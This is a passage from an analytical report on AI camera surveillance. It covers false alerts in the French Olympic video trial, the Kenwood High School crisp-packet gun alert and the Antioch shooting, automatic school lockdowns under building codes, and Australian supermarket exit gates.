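Other errors also had ordinary causes. In a flat picture, a person standing on the platform can seem to be on the track, because their head and chest cover the rails. The software mistook passengers getting off a train for intruders. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing site, branches, animals and insects set off alerts. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from puddles, reflections and the like. The software also reported people sitting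 still, especially homeless people, as abandoned objects. It mistook car headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset for fires, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a fallen person.

The trial produced hardly any evidence about missed events. To find them, somebody has to watch the footage without the software's help, and the users seldom did. SNCF had planned to measure recall but ran out of time. It did search its incident reports for events that the software should have detected, and found none. When Gare de Lyon had crowding problems on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up to measure density was in a position to detect them. The committee would have liked staff to leave bags unattended, or walk into forbidden zones, to test whether the software detected them.

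Some of the good results may therefore come from strict settings. RATP set the speed that triggers a crowd movement alert so high that it got none during the Games. Users often asked for a density alert only when more than ten people stood together at over five per square metre. Such limits produce few false alerts, but nobody knows how many real events went unreported.

The share of SNCF's alerts that were correct rose from 34% during 23 days of preparation to 58% afterwards. The committee credits such gains to better settings and more practice, since nobody had retrained the detectors on the stations' own footage.

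The alerts led to few interventions: one by the Paris police, seven by SNCF and the one in Cannes. RATP's operators passed 62 cases to the control room. RATP describes all 62 as interventions, but staff went to look in only a few. These numbers understate what the software could do elsewhere, because an average of 30,000 police and gendarmes a day were on duty in the Paris region during the Olympics and would have noticed most incidents themselves. The Paris police intervened at Vaires-sur-Marne, on a large stretch of land without permanent patrols.

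All four users still wanted to keep the system, or at least to prolong the trial. Five of SNCF's six video operators were in favour, and one said the false alerts did not bother him because he always understood what had caused them. A Paris police officer was less enthusiastic, calling the system "perhaps the future, not the present". Staff in Cannes had serious doubts after the festival but were satisfied by the end of the year. SNCF's operators received about 28 alerts a day from up to 300 cameras, which helps to explain why they were more positive. Their approval is good evidence that the workload was bearable, but they could not judge what the software had missed.

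Dumont and de La Gontrie, the two senators who reviewed the trial, judged the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or dropping it, and recommended a longer trial with better evaluation. A law of August 2026 has since extended the trial to the end of 2030, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026).

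### Why test scores do not carry over to a site

Before the French interior ministry chose its suppliers, a national laboratory tested five competing products on video the ministry had prepared. Results on site differed from those in the laboratory. The Comité d'évaluation attributes this to, among other things, the distance between camera and people, the weather, the light, the crowds and the furniture. Staff had adjusted many of the cameras in fine weather and had to switch some of them off when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics.

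The trial did not include anomaly detectors, which score how far a scene departs from ordinary footage, but they have the same problem. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, measured it on four public datasets of campus scenes. Rashidi used a deliberately simple method in which ready-made image networks turned each frame into a list of numbers, and a frame's score was its distance from the five most similar normal frames. The normal frames came first from the dataset under test and then from one of the others. The table gives averages over four networks.

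| Measure | Normal footage from the same dataset | Normal footage from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (0.5 is guessing) | 0.704 | 0.499 |
| Equal error rate | 0.349 | 0.502 |
| Normal frames wrongly flagged per hour, at 90% recall | 26,406 | 32,456 |

The results in the right-hand column are no better than chance. A program that flagged nine frames in ten at random would also have a recall of 90%, and at ten frames a second it would wrongly flag 32,400 normal frames an hour. The network with the best result on its own dataset, an AUC of 0.901, had the lowest average on the others. Rashidi's explanation is that it had learned one camera's normal view in such detail that it treated any other background as abnormal.

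The hourly figures are a poor guide to how many alerts a product would raise, because they count single frames. A real system would join neighbouring frames into one alert and usually require the detection to persist. Published detectors also often report an AUC above 0.85 on these datasets, well above Rashidi's average. The drop from one scene to another is better supported, because it occurred in all four networks and a second way of calculating the score gave almost the same result. But Rashidi's study is a preprint by one researcher, and it does not test whether detectors built specially for video transfer better.

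Surveillance does not always mean testing on an unfamiliar scene, though Rashidi says it does "by definition". An owner can record a few weeks of normal footage from each camera and build the model on that, as in the left-hand column. The college did not do this, and in France the rules forbade it. Even a model built on footage from its own camera can go out of date when somebody moves a bench.

Test sets also contain too many incidents. In Rashidi's four, between 6% and 82% of frames show something abnormal. *Cerberus* (2025) makes the same criticism of test data and adds versions in which only 5% and 1% of frames are abnormal. AUC does not depend on the share of abnormal frames, so it cannot show how that share affects an operator's work. A detector with the equal error rate in the left-hand column catches 65% of abnormal frames and wrongly flags 35% of normal ones. If 82% of frames are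 abnormal, 89% of its flags are right. If 1% are abnormal, fewer than 2% are right, although the detector and its AUC are the same.

The labels also differ from what an owner wants reported. These datasets count a bicycle on a footpath or a person running as abnormal, so a detector is scored as correct for reporting them. A security guard would class most of these alerts, like those for SNCF's cleaning equipment, as correct but useless.

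## Weapon alarms and police calls in schools

Baltimore County, Maryland, has a school district much like the invented one with 7,000 cameras in the last section. In 2023 it began connecting its existing cameras to gun-detection software from Omnilert, a Virginia company. The contract runs to May 2027, according to The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023). On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software reported a possible gun outside Kenwood High School, which was in fact a packet of crisps. Three officials looked at the alert and cancelled it within two minutes, but police still came and handcuffed four teenagers at gunpoint.

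### Who checks the picture and who calls the police

Omnilert's detector looks for objects that resemble firearms. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), detections that reach a set threshold go to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who discard most of them and forward the rest to the school district. The alert can include video and an enlarged picture of the suspected weapon. The district's safety department then validates or cancels the alert and is supposed to notify the police only after validating it.

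Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says the district's own safety professionals are the first people to review an alert, leaving out Omnilert's staff. But CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling* quotes an Omnilert spokesperson saying the company had "verified and forwarded" the Kenwood image within seconds. Omnilert's account of the order is probably right, because Maryland's inspector general for education, who investigated the case, calculated how many flagged objects the company's monitoring filters out. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) explains that suppliers sell this monitoring as an optional extra, so other Omnilert customers may not have it.

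The sources also give different numbers of cameras. The district says "over 7,000", the figure Omnilert announced in 2023. The inspector general's figure was 9,500, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The district may have added cameras since 2023, or one of the figures may include cameras that the software does not analyse.

ZeroEyes, a competitor, leaves the decision to its own analysts. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the software usually sends images of apparent guns to a remote operations centre, where somebody validates them, and an alert then goes automatically to the local police.

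| Step | Omnilert in Baltimore County | ZeroEyes |
|---|---|---|
| First human check | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Analyst in ZeroEyes' operations centre |
| Second check | District safety officials, who can cancel | None before the alert goes to the police |
| Police call | District safety department, once it has validated the alert | Automatic, once the analyst has confirmed the gun |

Both arrangements are human confirmation, but in Baltimore County a second group of people can still overrule the company.

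The second check took up to two minutes at Kenwood, whereas suppliers claim that the whole process, from capturing the image to sending officers, takes less than five seconds. If that is accurate, the analyst can do little more than glance at the picture. A ZeroEyes spokesperson told Undark that the analysts' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun, and that they never see a live feed. This protects students' privacy, but it also means the analyst has not seen the person take the object out of a bag or put it to their mouth.

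### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting with three friends for a lift home after football practice. He had a packet of Doritos.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:30 p.m. | The four students are waiting outside the school |
| 7:04 | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | The district's head of school safety, its safety manager and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
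| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local police station because it is after school hours |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The district published most of these times. The first time and the 7:21 dispatch come from the court complaint the four students filed in November 2026, as summarised in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

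Allen told WMAR-2 News, a local television station, that "like eight cop cars" arrived and officers got out with their guns pointed at him. In their complaint, the students say there were at least six cars and allege that officers ordered all four of them onto their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their belongings. The officers found no gun. As they left, according to the complaint, one officer thanked the students for not running away, which "would have been a real problem". A month later, Allen was in therapy and avoiding the benches where the police had found him, his grandfather told The Banner.

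The gun alert had been cancelled as a false alarm eleven minutes before the principal contacted the resource officer, but the district says she did not know this. According to the inspector general's report, published in November 2025, she received the alert as a text message, followed its link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. Investigators concluded that somebody zooming in on a phone could overlook the second text message, which announced the cancellation. The principal told them that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and heard from the police that the school grounds were clear.

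The students' lawyer is more critical. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, he argues that the principal overrode the cancellation and questions her authority to do so. No court has yet ruled on this. Either way, cancelling the alert stopped only the official referral to the police. The picture was still on other people's phones, and a telephone call was enough to start a police response.

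### Fifteen people with the same alert

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The Maryland Center for School Safety, a state agency, presents having several recipients as a precaution, because one person may see a real gun that another misses. But each extra recipient is also another person who may act on an alert that others have cancelled. If each recipient had a 1% chance of overlooking a cancellation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 15 would overlook it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%.

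Most of the people who receive an alert will do nothing, because the district sends copies to administrators for information only. The procedure depends on all of them remembering that. It also depends on the police, and the inspector general found that the district loses control of an alert once officers are involved. According to the complaint, the cancellation went to everyone who had received the alert, including the ten people in the police department. The local station still sent officers to look for an armed person.

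The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train its senior staff and the police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everybody sees an alert in the same form. The last recommendation seems the most useful, provided the app makes a cancellation impossible to miss, for example by covering the picture with it. Training seems less dependable because people have to apply it correctly every time something looks like a gun. Investigators were also told that administrators had received training in person before the system went live, but could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance records.

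In 2025 Omnilert said that its system had "operated as designed", and the district's superintendent also said that it had done what it was supposed to do. This is a fair description of the detector and the first two checks, but the list of recipients and the text messages were also part of the design, and they failed. By November 2026 the company had apologised to the students for the fear they had felt, while still defending its system, and had added that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

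### What the software reacted to

The inspector general's investigators wrote that the system had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. This finding is narrower than most headlines, which reported that the software had mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun. Allen was holding something near his hip or pocket that was tilted a little and stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews also cites the object's reflective properties, and an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet. When the police showed Allen the picture, he did not agree that it looked like a gun. He had been holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out", he said in an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (2025).

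The narrower finding matters for prevention, although the alert was just as wrong. Training the detector to recognise crisp packets would not help much if a hand at a certain angle can set it off, because people hold phones, keys and drinks cans in the same way. In Cannes, the French trial's software had reported guns when somebody stretched out an arm.

According to the complaint, the software gave the object a score of 90%. The lawsuit treats this as the probability that a firearm was present, and a principal who saw "90%" beside a picture might well do the same. By the county's own figures, the chance that an alert needs the police is far lower.

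### The dispute about racial bias

Allen and his three friends are Black. The inspector general had received complaints that the software picked out students of colour and disadvantaged students more often than others, but found no evidence of bias. The stated reason is that the software does not use race or gender and focuses on a moving object.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. He expects the software to raise false alerts more often for Black people, especially those with dark skin, and he doubts that the principal would have alerted anybody if the boys had been white. When asked whether the same failures would have happened with white students, the students' lawyer answered "Probably not".

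The inspector general's reasoning does not fully answer the first point. A detector that has no information about race can still make more mistakes with some people than with others, for instance if a dark object is harder to make out against a dark hand. Like the inspector general, ZeroEyes argues from what its software leaves out, saying there is "no risk of bias" because its platform stores no biometric data and does not recognise faces. A better test would compare false alerts per hour on camera for students with lighter and darker skin, in similar light and at similar distances. If the rates were equal, Davis would be wrong about the software. He could still be right about the people involved, because the test would not measure how the principal or the police would have treated white students.

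### What Baltimore County's alert figures mean

The inspector general's report contains two figures on alerts, which Matthews sets out. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software had flagged. Of the alerts that the company forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anybody to notify the police. If the two shares apply to the same alerts, the stages look like this:

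| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Objects the software flags | 10,000 |
| Omnilert's staff discard | 9,600 |
| Omnilert's staff forward to the district | 400 |
| District needs to notify the police | Fewer than 4 |

The students' lawsuit uses the second figure to claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* attributes the 99% to the inspector general. The two statements differ for several reasons.

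An alert can be justified even when police are not needed. Some of the county's alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Omnilert told The Baltimore Sun in 2023 that its customers' alerts had included guns brought in for show and tell and for TikTok challenges. Under a strict definition, an alert for a replica is false because no firearm is present, but few principals would want the software to ignore a realistic one. The 99% therefore includes toys, replicas and harmless objects, which the published shares do not separate.

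The figure also describes alerts that Omnilert's employees had already checked, so it measures the software and the staff together. The software alone did much worse when judged by whether the police were needed, which was true for fewer than one in 2,500 of the objects it flagged.

A third problem is that the word "rate" can be misread as the share of pictures that the software gets wrong. Suppose the software examines one frame a second from 7,000 cameras for 12 hours a day, or about 300 million frames. The students' lawyer speaks of 12 false positives a day in the county, which would fit the "thousands" of alerts that staff have received since 2023. If those 12 are forwarded alerts, the software flags about 300 objects a day, or one for every million frames. The 99% therefore cannot be the share of pictures it gets wrong. As in the invented district, errors in a tiny share of pictures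 are enough to produce such a figure when guns are this rare.

The 1% figure is still the right one for deciding whether a forwarded alert should call the police automatically. Because less than 1% of forwarded alerts justify a police call, automatic calls would do more good than harm only if the benefit of a justified call were more than 99 times the harm of an unjustified one. The Kenwood incident showed that this harm can be serious.

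The figures may also help to explain why the principal and the safety office reacted differently. At 12 alerts a day, the central safety staff know from experience that almost all of them come to nothing. Each of the 165 schools averages only about one alert a fortnight, so a principal has far less experience with them and more reason to take each one seriously. Some schools probably see many more alerts than others.

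Neither percentage measures missed guns. Omnilert says it sets a low threshold for sending pictures to people because missing a real gun is "the worst possible outcome". This is reasonable if the people who check the pictures are reliable. To learn whether the low threshold works, the district would have to list the guns that staff found by other means and check whether any camera had a clear view of them.

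### The clarinet in Florida

A few months after Kenwood, a school in Florida that used ZeroEyes went into lockdown because of a clarinet. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* describes the case as a mistake by the software, but under the company's procedure an analyst should have looked at the picture before anything happened, and this check did not prevent the lockdown.

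At 20 metres, the wide-angle camera described earlier records 32 pixels per metre, so a clarinet about 65 centimetres long and three wide would appear about 21 pixels long and one pixel wide. Enlarging the image adds no detail, so an analyst who sees a thin dark line in someone's hands has little to go on except the detector's classification of it as a gun. The distance and the camera in Florida may have been different, but human review of the same image cannot recover detail that the camera did not record.

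A teacher might know that a student plays in the band, but the Kenwood case suggests that schools should not rely on somebody in the building to confirm every alert. Omnilert's staff wrongly approved the alert at Kenwood within seconds. Officials who looked at it for less than two minutes reached the right answer, but the person responsible for the school raised the alarm afterwards. Two cases are too few to establish how long a reviewer needs, and the experiments on human checking described in a later section are better evidence.

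### The gun at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killed a 16-year-old student, wounded at least one other and then shot himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school but raised no alert.

Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun had not been visible and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized". NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports that the student's lawsuit quotes a school district spokesman as saying that the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". If the spokesman was right, a camera may have had a view of the gun, but from too far away for the software to detect it.

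Omnilert's marketing director wrote to Undark that there were cameras at the location, but that the student did not show the weapon within view of any camera "running visual gun detection". His statement leaves open whether a camera without the software recorded the gun. The company has since recommended switching the software on for every suitable camera.

Maryland's school districts usually connect only some of a school's cameras to weapon detection software because of the cost. The Maryland Center for School Safety gives the yearly licence as $100 to $300 per camera, so a school with 60 cameras would pay $6,000 to $18,000 a year to cover them all, plus any charge for monitoring. A district that saves money by connecting only 20 covers the places where it considers an attack likely, but an attacker may choose others.

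Even full camera coverage would miss a gun in a bag or under a jacket. Metal detectors can find hidden weapons, but Antioch had none at the time of the shooting. The district installed walk-through weapon scanners there days later.

### The case for saving time

The suppliers' best argument is that a camera may detect a gun before the first shot. If someone crosses a car park with a rifle, the school has a minute or two in which people can hide and the police can set off, but there may be nobody outside to notice. A detector that runs continuously has an advantage there. Omnilert also offers to start responses such as locking doors. The next section covers the dangers of doing so.

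How much time the software saves depends on when the attacker shows the gun. At Antioch, the attacker fired all ten shots within 17 seconds. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal contacted the resource officer. If a gunman draws only when he is ready to fire, an alert five seconds later cannot bring the police in time, although it may still warn people elsewhere in the building to hide.

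David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, told a reporter that he has "never seen a school shooting where there was a lack of notification", and he would rather districts spent the money for weapon alarms on things such as counsellors. His objection is strong for the period after the first shot, when everybody can hear what is happening. It is weaker against the claim that matters most to the suppliers, that their systems can give warning earlier. Testing that claim would require knowing how many attackers carried a visible gun past a working camera, and for how long.

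The companies' figures do not fill this gap. In 2023 Omnilert said that it had never encountered an active shooter at a customer's site and that its software had led to one arrest. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 guns, including fake ones. Its 2026 figures are about 4,000 alerts and more than 160 apprehensions, or roughly one apprehension for every 25 alerts. ZeroEyes also sells to public transport operators, so its totals probably cover more than schools.

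An apprehension is better evidence than an alert, because a police officer has at least met the person. But it does not show that the person had a real gun or was about to use it, or that nobody would have reported them without the software. The company's total also leaves out any guns its cameras missed. Some of the 160 cases may have been very valuable, but an outsider would have to check each one to find out.

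Beidi Dong of George Mason University, who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the subject, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. The Maryland Center for School Safety found no definitive research showing that weapon detection systems of any kind reduce incidents. Seven Maryland districts reported that their schools had become safer, with one citing a "huge deterrent effect", but their systems included walk-through scanners as well as cameras, so the reports do not show that gun-detection software made the schools safer.

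School shootings are too rare for one district to judge the software by comparing the years before and after installing it. A district could much more easily have staff carry replica guns past its cameras outside school hours and record how many the software reports, at what distance and after how many seconds. It could also publish every alert, classified as a real gun, a replica, a harmless object or no object. Maryland's agency planned to collect formal evaluations of the products' effectiveness and bias for a final report due by December 2026.

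## Doors and gates that lock people in

At Kenwood, a mistaken alert reached the police because a principal passed it on. Software can also send an alert to a building's locks. Schools do this to keep attackers out, and supermarkets use a related method to stop people leaving with unpaid goods. In both places, the effect on people inside depends less on the detector than on how the lock works and who can open it.

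### From the alert to the lock

An event rule needs other equipment to lock a door. Video management software, which records and displays the camera pictures, usually receives the alert and looks up the rule. SecurityInformed describes such a link between Omnilert's gun detector and the video management software Wisenet WAVE. A detected gun can trigger operations such as notifications, and once somebody has verified the detection, the response can include locking doors.

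The command to lock goes to the access control system, which also controls whose card opens which door. Omnilert (2023) announced a connection to Avigilon's access control products, and Avigilon advertises that its "lockdown plans" can start at the same moment as Omnilert's response. A lockdown plan is essentially a stored list of doors and what each one should do. A small controller near each door carries out the plan by switching the lock's current on or off.

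Whether a door stays locked without power depends on the lock. An electromagnetic lock uses a magnet on the door frame to grip a steel plate on the door while current flows. It is fail-safe, meaning that it unlocks when the power fails. A fail-secure lock stays locked without power, and typically needs current for the outer handle to work. Its inner handle is usually mechanical, so people can leave with or without power.

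People can still easily get out through a door with a fail-secure lock if it has a mechanical inner handle. During a power cut at night, a school with such doors stays closed to strangers, while a school with electromagnetic locks is open to the street. DASMA, a trade association of American door manufacturers, describes an exit door as fail-safe if it can be opened when the access control system loses power. Its stated aim is that nobody should be "involuntarily locked inside buildings".

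### What the codes require

The 2021 International Building Code sets out several ways to lock an exit door electrically. It is a model text that American states and cities adopt, often with changes. The table gives the main conditions, as reproduced in *2021 IBC Electromagnetic Locks*.

| Arrangement | How a person inside gets out | What else unlocks the door |
|---|---|---|
| Release by the door's own handle or bar | One hand on the handle cuts the power to the lock, and the door opens at once | Loss of power |
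| Release by sensor | A sensor detects the person approaching. A button marked "PUSH TO EXIT", within five feet (1.5 metres) of the door, cuts the power for at least 30 seconds | Loss of power to the lock or the sensor, the fire alarm, sprinklers |
| Delayed exit | Pushing for up to three seconds starts a countdown that nobody can stop, and the door opens within 15 seconds | Loss of power, sprinklers, fire detection |

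The exit button is particularly important when software controls the lock. According to Campus Safety's *Means of Egress Make Every Second Count*, both the button and the motion sensor must work independently of the access control unit, so a mistaken lockdown command or a crashed server should not disable them. The National Fire Protection Association's *Life Safety Code* (NFPA 101) has very similar conditions for such doors, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Door locking requirements in NFPA 101*.

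These safeguards make a door less secure against an attacker. After somebody inside presses the button, an electromagnetic lock stays open for at least 30 seconds, so people outside can also enter. A fire alarm unlocks every sensor-released door until staff reset the alarm system. A lock with a mechanical inner handle avoids both problems, because the outside can stay locked while people leave.

A delayed exit is the only arrangement in the table that can hold someone who wants to leave, and the code limits it narrowly. Shops, offices and factories may use it if they have sprinklers or automatic fire detection throughout, but schools may use it only for classrooms with fewer than 50 people. With official approval, the delay can be 30 seconds. In most buildings, nobody may have to pass through more than one such door to get out. An alarm sounds near the door, and a sign must say how long the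 door will take to open. Once something such as a fire has switched off the delay, it can be switched back on only by hand.

NFPA (2021) permits a locked classroom door if staff can lock it from inside without opening it, and if people inside can get out with one motion and without a key, a tool or special knowledge. NFPA (2022) repeats these conditions in a revision for existing schools. The International Building Code, as quoted in Retrofit, similarly requires that a single motion release every latch and lock on any exit door, so a teacher may not add a separate bolt that people have to undo before they turn the handle.

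None of these provisions settles whether software may give the command to lock. The school section of the 2021 code, in *2021 IBC Locking arrangements in educational occupancies*, permits "remote locking or unlocking of doors from an approved location". It does not require a person at that location to make the decision. The wording could therefore cover a command sent by a server, although it suggests a person pressing a button in an office. "Approved" means acceptable to the local building official, who could ask what sends the command before approving the location.

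The 2027 edition keeps the phrase and extends it to outer doors. Woestman (2024) made the proposal, *E57-24*, for the Builders Hardware Manufacturers Association, whose members sell locks. Its main change is to require that classroom doors be lockable from inside the room and outer doors from inside the building. According to iDigHardware's *Code update requiring lockable doors* (2024), written by a specialist in door hardware, remote locking is meant to add to these requirements, not replace them. The new edition will apply only where a state or city adopts it, and then mainly to new buildings and renovations.

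European standards also concentrate on the door. According to DHF, a British trade body for door and hardware companies, EN 1125 covers panic exits in public places, where more than 60 people may not know how the door works, and EN 179 covers emergency exits for smaller numbers of people who have usually had training. EN 13637 covers electrically controlled exits. According to iTeh Standards' *Building hardware*, such a system has a device for requesting release, a lock and a controller, and may include a time delay or a "denied exit mode". The name suggests that the door can stay shut even when somebody has asked to leave. National law, rather than the product standard, decides which buildings may use that mode.

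EN 13637 excludes any part of a security system not directly involved in controlling the exit door, according to GlobalSpec's *EN 13637* (2015). A camera and its detector would normally fall outside the standard, even if their alert causes the door to lock. An inspector could therefore approve every part of the exit without learning how often the software will signal the door to lock.

### Lockdown within five seconds

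Omnilert sells gun detection software that can trigger an automatic lockdown within seconds. In the press release for its third-generation software, Omnilert says the detector identifies a gun in a fraction of a second, its monitoring staff can verify the detection in as little as three seconds, and a response can start two seconds later. The response can include calling the police, locking doors and sounding alarms. Customers can instead have their own security team or an outside service verify detections, according to Security Today's *Evolv Integrates Omnilert's AI Gun Detection Technology into Evolv Extend* (2023).

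This is human confirmation, since the doors stay as they are until a person approves the picture. But that person judges only whether the picture shows a gun. Nobody decides at that moment whether locking the doors would help the people nearby, because the school settled that when it wrote the plan. The checker may be hundreds of miles away and may never have seen the building. The system sends a short video clip with the still pictures, but watching a five-second clip to the end takes longer than the advertised three seconds.

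If Kenwood had set its doors to lock at the first approval, by Omnilert's staff, the false alert would have locked them well before district officials cancelled it. The four students, who were outside, could not have gone back in.

Other companies are less clear about the person's role in a lockdown. Intel's *AI that Helps Operators See What Matters* lists "real-time intrusion detection with automated lock-down" among the uses for sites such as substations and ports. Intel also promises on the same page that a trained operator reviews every high-stakes alert before any action. The two statements are compatible only if the operator approves the lockdown first or Intel does not count a lockdown as high-stakes, and a buyer would have to ask Intel which is the case.

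A lockdown affects people differently depending on where they are. The table is for a plan that locks classroom doors and outer doors on the outside but lets people open them from the inside.

| Where people are | A real gun, in the place reported | No gun | A real gun, somewhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a room | The door is a barrier, and they can still leave | Fear and lost time | They may stay in a room that they ought to leave |
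| In a corridor | They cannot enter the rooms unless somebody opens a door for them | They wait in the corridor | They may be shut out of rooms in the very corridor the attacker enters |
| Outside | They cannot come in and have to run | They wait outside | The attacker may be outside with them |
| On the way to help | They need a key or a card that still works | A nurse may reach a sick pupil late | They may start at the wrong door |

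People in the corridor are in the worst position during a lockdown. Between lessons, most of a school's pupils may be there, and a system that automatically locks every classroom would shut them all out at once. A teacher who locks the door by hand can first look into the corridor and pull in the nearest pupils. After an automatic lockdown, the teacher can still open the door from inside, because the code requires it, but may have to do so as an attacker approaches.

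Misjudging an attacker's location can be as harmful as misidentifying a gun. An alert identifies a camera, so the plan has to specify which doors to lock for each camera. A person running at five metres a second covers 25 metres in the five seconds Omnilert advertises, which may be enough to get through a door before it locks. The locked door then does not protect anyone on the attacker's side. The Antioch attacker was a student already inside the school, so locking the outer doors would not have kept him out.

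Since 2018 the building code has required that staff or emergency services be able to unlock a classroom from outside with a key or other approved means, so that they can give aid quickly, according to iDigHardware. The 2027 edition requires at least one door that can be unlocked this way on each face of a building. A lockdown plan that cancels ordinary staff cards can delay aid unless somebody at the scene has a card or key that still works.

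The case for locking doors quickly is nevertheless good. Woestman cites the commission on the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, which recommended classroom doors that lock from the inside and outer doors capable of a "full perimeter lockdown". He also cites reports that the gunman in the 2022 shooting at Robb Elementary in Uvalde, Texas, entered through a door that could be locked only from the outside, and that people inside could not tell whether it was locked. According to one survey, a quarter of American public schools have classrooms that teachers cannot lock from the inside.

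Most of this is an argument for better locks, which a teacher can work from inside without any camera. An automatic command helps at doors with nobody near them, particularly outer doors, but only if they are already shut. According to Woestman, teachers at Uvalde propped outer doors open with rocks and used wedges and magnets to stop inner doors from latching. An electronic system with a position sensor on each door could have shown the office which ones were ajar, which would also have been useful on ordinary days.

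A school that wants automatic locking would do best to start with the outer doors, locking them only against entry, and let the people in each classroom decide whether to lock it. Even locking the outer doors needs far stronger evidence than sounding a siren does, under the rule that weighs the harm of a wrong action against the benefit of a right one. In Florida, a clarinet sent a school into lockdown even though the supplier's staff had checked the alert.

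### Supermarket gates that wait for payment

Australian supermarkets have installed software-controlled gates. Woolworths started a trial in August 2023 at its store in Fairfield, New South Wales, and planned to add five more. According to The New Daily, sensors on the roof detect each person who enters and assign them a temporary digital identity. When the person pays at a checkout, the system links the payment to that identity, and the gate opens as they approach. Woolworths said that the sensors were not cameras, that the system could not identify anybody, and that it deleted the identity when the shopper left.

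Coles, the other large chain, installed gates on a larger scale. In Wollongong, its rooftop sensors track customers at the self-service checkouts, and the gate stays shut if they have not paid, according to the Illawarra Mercury. By early 2024, Coles had gates in 267 stores and cameras to detect unscanned items in 305, according to iTnews' *Digital sales up strongly for Coles*. In *The secret sauce of Coles' and Woolworths' profits* (2024), Lauren Kelly, who researches supermarket technology, mentions ceiling cameras, although Woolworths had said its gates used none.

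This kind of gate opens only when there is evidence of payment. If that evidence is missing or incomplete, the gate stays shut, even if the system has not detected theft. The table shows how this rule would apply in some ordinary situations. Stores may have added exceptions that they have not described.

| What the shopper does | What the system has stored | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pays and leaves | A payment for this identity | Opens |
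| Buys nothing | No payment | Stays shut |
| Lets a partner pay for both | A payment for the partner's identity | Opens for the partner |
| Pays, but the sensors lose track and start a new identity | A payment for the old identity | Stays shut |
| Pays for one item and hides another | A payment for this identity | Opens |
| Follows closely behind a paying customer | No payment | Already open |

Coles gates stay shut by design for people who have bought nothing. A spokesperson confirmed that the gates "don't automatically open" for them and that staff open them by hand. Losing track of a shopper is a fault, the same one that restarts the count for a visitor who walks behind a pillar. In a supermarket the sensors have to follow people past shelves, trolleys and each other.

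The problem is harder when one shopper pays for another. The store could hold the gate open long enough for a family, but a stranger walking close behind them could then get through too. It could treat people who enter together as one customer, but two friends who separate in the store may pay at different tills.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the people a gate stops are honest. The Illawarra Mercury cites a survey of 1,063 people by Finder, a comparison website, in which 5% admitted stealing at a self-service checkout in the past year. If each of them shopped weekly and stole once, that would be about one visit in 1,000. Suppose a store has 2,000 self-service customers a day and twice that rate, so four people a day try to leave without paying for anything. If another 2% buy nothing and the sensors lose track of 1% of those who pay, the gate wrongly holds about 60 people:

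4 / (4 + 40 + 20) = 6%

Only one in 16 people stopped at the closed gate is then a thief. The true share may be even lower, because many thieves pay for something, which opens the gate. An employee who releases 60 honest customers a day also has little reason to look closely at the four thieves.

The retailers have a reasonable case for trying to reduce losses. *Aldi updates select stores with new security tech* puts losses at three to four per cent after shops introduce self-service checkouts, compared with one per cent with cashiers. Coles said in early 2024 that loss, mostly from theft, had reduced its half-year results by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 a year earlier. It credited the gates and the checkout cameras with significant savings. The Nightly's *Coles boss Leah Weckert says customers can expect more specials* also reports that stock loss fell after Coles installed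 gates at hundreds of stores.

These figures do not show how much the gates contributed. Coles introduced gates and checkout cameras in the same period, and already had trolley locks in some stores. The Financial Review reports that it was also putting gates into the worst affected stores first, and stores with exceptionally high losses tend to improve somewhat anyway. Comparing similar stores with and without gates would be much more informative. By August 2026, Coles's chief executive was describing a "slight uptick in theft and threatening situations" across the industry, according to Inside FMCG (2026). That does not prove the gates have failed, because nobody knows how much theft there would have been without them.

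### Shoppers' accounts and the retailers' replies

Most of the reported failures come from customers' accounts, which journalists and websites repeated without checking the stores' records. These accounts fit well with how the gate works, but they cannot show how common the problem is.

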